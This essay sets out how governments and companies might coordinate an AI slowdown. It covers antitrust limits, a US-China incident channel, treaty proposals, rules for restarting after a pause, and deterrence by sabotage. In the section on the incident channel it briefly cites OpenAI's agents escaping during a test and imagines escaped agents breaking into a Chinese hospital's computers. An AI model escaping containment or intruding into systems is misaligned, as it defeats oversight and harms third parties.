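On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition on slowing AI development mentioned earlier. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) noted that there were 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

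The letter's signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They say "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believes AI development may one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

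On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Yet in November Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it now, but the two statements suggest that developers agree more about building the tools for a pause than about when to use them.

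### Why companies can't simply agree on a pace

American companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models limits what customers can buy. Each company is still free to slow down on its own. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to make such agreements.

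A safety motive may not protect a joint pause from antitrust law. A society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would be unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the society could not justify its rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim. An agreement only on how to test models would be easier to defend, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against any harm to competition.

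In his September essay, Amodei calls on AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He says some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The president could supervise a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Or a law could set the rate of progress directly, so that companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with their rivals.

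Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested another arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would use the same auditor and agree to pause related work if the auditor found dangerous capabilities in any of their models. They could then coordinate without telling each other their plans. But they would still be competitors agreeing to hold back, so they would probably need an exemption too.

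An antitrust exemption could also enable a cartel, since executives who may lawfully discuss delaying their models might go on to discuss prices. A narrow exemption would cover only training and safety, require an official to attend the meetings, and expire after a fixed time. Most of the companies also sell in Europe, where an American exemption would not protect them.

### A channel for AI incidents

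China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and says "by November" instead of "in November".

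Neither text limits how fast either country may develop AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements don't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

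Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of American administration. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

The new channel could prevent a government from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a danger raised by a Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina. Suppose an American company's agents escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. A warning from Washington before the hospital notices would be fairly convincing, because a deliberate attacker probably wouldn't alert the victim. The same message a day after the hospital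 discovers the intrusion would be less convincing, because a deliberate attacker might send it too.

The scholar considers a sweeping agreement between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommends narrow cooperation, such as joint exercises and exchanges about safety tests. Events in November gave this view some support. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on friendly terms, but their dispute over American restrictions on AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

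### Proposals for an international slowdown

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to enforce the agreement worldwide.

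The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Inspectors would check how owners use their chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

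The agreement also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because better methods would undermine a limit on computing. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the legal limit after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

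The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development before any treaty is agreed. Lifland writes that it should do this as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He suggests two possible deals, one of which is Scher and colleagues' draft. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

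| Proposal | What it limits | How anyone checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research towards superintelligence | Chip inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | When safety methods have worked for years and experts agree that they are effective |
| AI Futures Project | American AI research and development at first, then whatever a deal covers | Depends on the deal | When developers know with high confidence how to build the AI safely, or if talks fail and China races |
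| Amodei | The rate of progress in democracies, and elsewhere if possible | Evaluators inside companies, with checks on authoritarian states still to be worked out | Development never stops, so nobody has to restart it |

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

The three plans in the table differ mainly because their supporters disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the research would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international deal probably necessary. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt that lasts decades.

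### How a pause can make a head start more valuable

A country that agrees to a long pause has to consider how the pause will end. AI developers could race to restart, much as countries could race to put missiles back on alert. The AI race could be worse because developers may accumulate chips and find better ways to use them during the pause.

Suppose two countries stop large training runs for two years. Each country doubles its stock of chips every year, and better methods make each chip three times as effective every year. After two years, each country has four times as many chips, and each chip is nine times as effective, so its next model can use the equivalent of 36 times as much computing power as its last.

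| What continues during the two years | Possible increase for the next model |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 36 times |
| Research only | 9 times |
| Chip production only | 4 times |
| Neither | None |

Suppose one country restarts 30 days before the other. Without a pause, each country's effective computing power would have grown sixfold a year, so a 30-day lead would have given the leader about 16 per cent more. After the pause, the country that restarts first has, for 30 days, a model built on 36 times as much computing power as its rival's. The rival catches up when its own training run ends, unless the leader has used the new model to speed up its research.

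The example probably overstates the jump, since developers usually test new methods on a small scale before using all their chips on one run. But it supports limiting both chips and research during a long pause, as Scher and colleagues' research ban and tracking of new chips are meant to do. A pause of a few weeks, like those at OpenAI, is too short for many new chips or methods to accumulate.

### Rules for restarting

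Gradual resumption would reduce the advantage of restarting first. If the permitted size of a training run doubled every three months, developers would need more than 15 months to reach the full 36-fold increase. A country that took one step a month early would have at most twice its rival's computing power for that month. The side that waited would lose much less, so it would need to trust the other less, as in the earlier two-player example.

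A notice period would give rivals time to prepare. Suppose a country needs 60 days to get ready for a large training run, and inspectors take 20 days to notice that its rival has started one. Without notice, the country starts 80 days after its rival. If each side has to announce a restart 90 days ahead, both can start on the same day. An announcement might still set off a rush to prepare, much as Ford warned that faster monitoring could start a nuclear race sooner. The rush would do less harm if nobody could begin training until the 90 days were over.

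A country that wants to cheat would ignore both rules, so inspections have to continue after the pause ends. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could quickly break their proposed agreement because its chips would still exist. If a secret training run takes 90 days and inspectors discover it after 20, other governments have 70 days to respond. If better methods shorten the run to 15 days, it ends before inspectors discover it. A secret run would also be easier to hide during a restart, among the many permitted runs. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI.

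The parties also need a way to decide when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council. If both had to approve a restart, whichever country was behind could keep saying that AI was not yet safe while it caught up. A fixed end date would avoid that dispute, but both countries would prepare to start a large training run on that day, even if the safety research was unfinished.

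Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a globally monitored development project. If countries restarted only through a shared project, none would gain by going first. Each would still need assurance that the others were not running separate projects at home.

### Two races against imaginary rivals

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can start a race or keep one going. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier. But in 1942, while the American project was expanding, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb.

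In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project at about that time, after learning that Germany had given up its own. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

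The "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number seems to have been about four. The United States was already ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

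In both cases, officials inferred what a rival was doing largely from what it could do. They corrected their view when they got better evidence, but the programmes they had begun continued. A government that starts an AI race by mistake may likewise find it hard to stop, because by then companies will have built data centres and investors will expect a return.

### What could a government learn about a rival's AI?

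Satellites can photograph data centres, as they once photographed missile launchers, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could each overestimate their own strength and enter a confrontation that both expect to win. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they worry that China could be provoked into racing if the United States does.

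Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is secretly racing, and then learns of a huge new Chinese data centre. There is a 90 per cent chance that China would build one if it were racing, and a 60 per cent chance if it only wanted to serve more users. The discovery should raise the official's estimate only to 27 per cent.

An inspector who could tell training from ordinary use would provide much better evidence. Suppose inspections detect a secret training run 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A positive result would then raise the estimated chance of a secret run from 20 to 82 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to about 3 per cent. Such inspections would be useful even without an agreement to slow down, because a country could use them to rebut a rumour.

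Governments can also gather evidence without inspections by following chip sales and electricity use, recruiting spies and testing the models that rivals publish. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can study those models closely. But testers can learn little from a published model about a better one that its developer has kept secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

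*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", no state would try to dominate the world through AI because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps with cyberattacks on its training runs or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

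Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already roughly in this position, because a large AI project is hard to hide and easy to disrupt. To make the arrangement safer, they recommend telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. The plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust. Scher and colleagues would also allow countries to disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

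Sabotage is dangerous because it has to come before a rival succeeds. A president with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait until an attack is certain and still retaliate, but a government that waits too long to sabotage an AI project may lose its chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states would have an incentive to start a preventive war if they believed that AI would let an adversary dominate them.

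Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's training run will produce such an AI, which would do the government 100 units of harm. Sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and brings retaliation that does 20 units of harm. If the government acts now, it expects 26 units of harm: 20 from retaliation and 6 from the chance that the run is dangerous and sabotage fails. If it waits a month to find out whether the run is dangerous, it has to act only in the 30 per cent of cases where it is. In those cases it expects 40 units of harm, 20 from retaliation and 20 from the chance that sabotage fails. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 30 per cent of 40, or 12, so it should wait.

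But suppose the rival is moving its chips into bunkers, and in a month sabotage will work only 20 per cent of the time. The expected loss from waiting rises to 30 per cent of 100, or 30, so the government should act now, even though the run is probably harmless. The rival, fearing sabotage, has good reason to hide its chips and finish quickly, which pushes the government to act even sooner. Schelling's householder and burglar had the same problem. Inspections could ease the pressure by letting the government find out sooner whether the run is dangerous, and a promise by the rival not to move its chips would keep open the government's option to act later.

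### The case against slowing down

People who oppose a slowdown mainly fear that an authoritarian state would take the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out this argument in detail. If the first country to build AGI can dominate all others, an authoritarian winner could end free elections and make its rule permanent. And if AI improves itself rapidly, even a short delay could decide who wins. Amodei also fears an authoritarian lead, which is partly why he wants to slow down without stopping.

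Delay also postpones benefits such as cures for diseases, and it may do less for safety than its supporters hope. Researchers learn about the dangers of advanced AI partly by studying advanced models, and they increasingly use those models to do the research. A halt on building better models could therefore slow safety research too. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may be too weak to solve the safety problem or too untrustworthy to help with it.

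The economic stakes make a halt harder still. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Announcing a long pause might cause a crash, and voters who lost their savings would press the government to lift the pause early.

Opponents also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement with China. Scher and colleagues share some of these doubts and expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. They concede that inspections could leak secrets, that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and that their plan would give up the American lead. But they consider the present course more dangerous, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

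How much cheating matters depends on how far a hidden project could get. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries pause, and China secretly continues at a quarter of its normal speed. China would make six months' progress in two years and erase the American lead. If inspections held the hidden project to a tenth of normal speed, catching up would take five years. A short pause with moderately good inspections could therefore be safe for the United States, while a halt of several decades would need inspections that caught almost everything.
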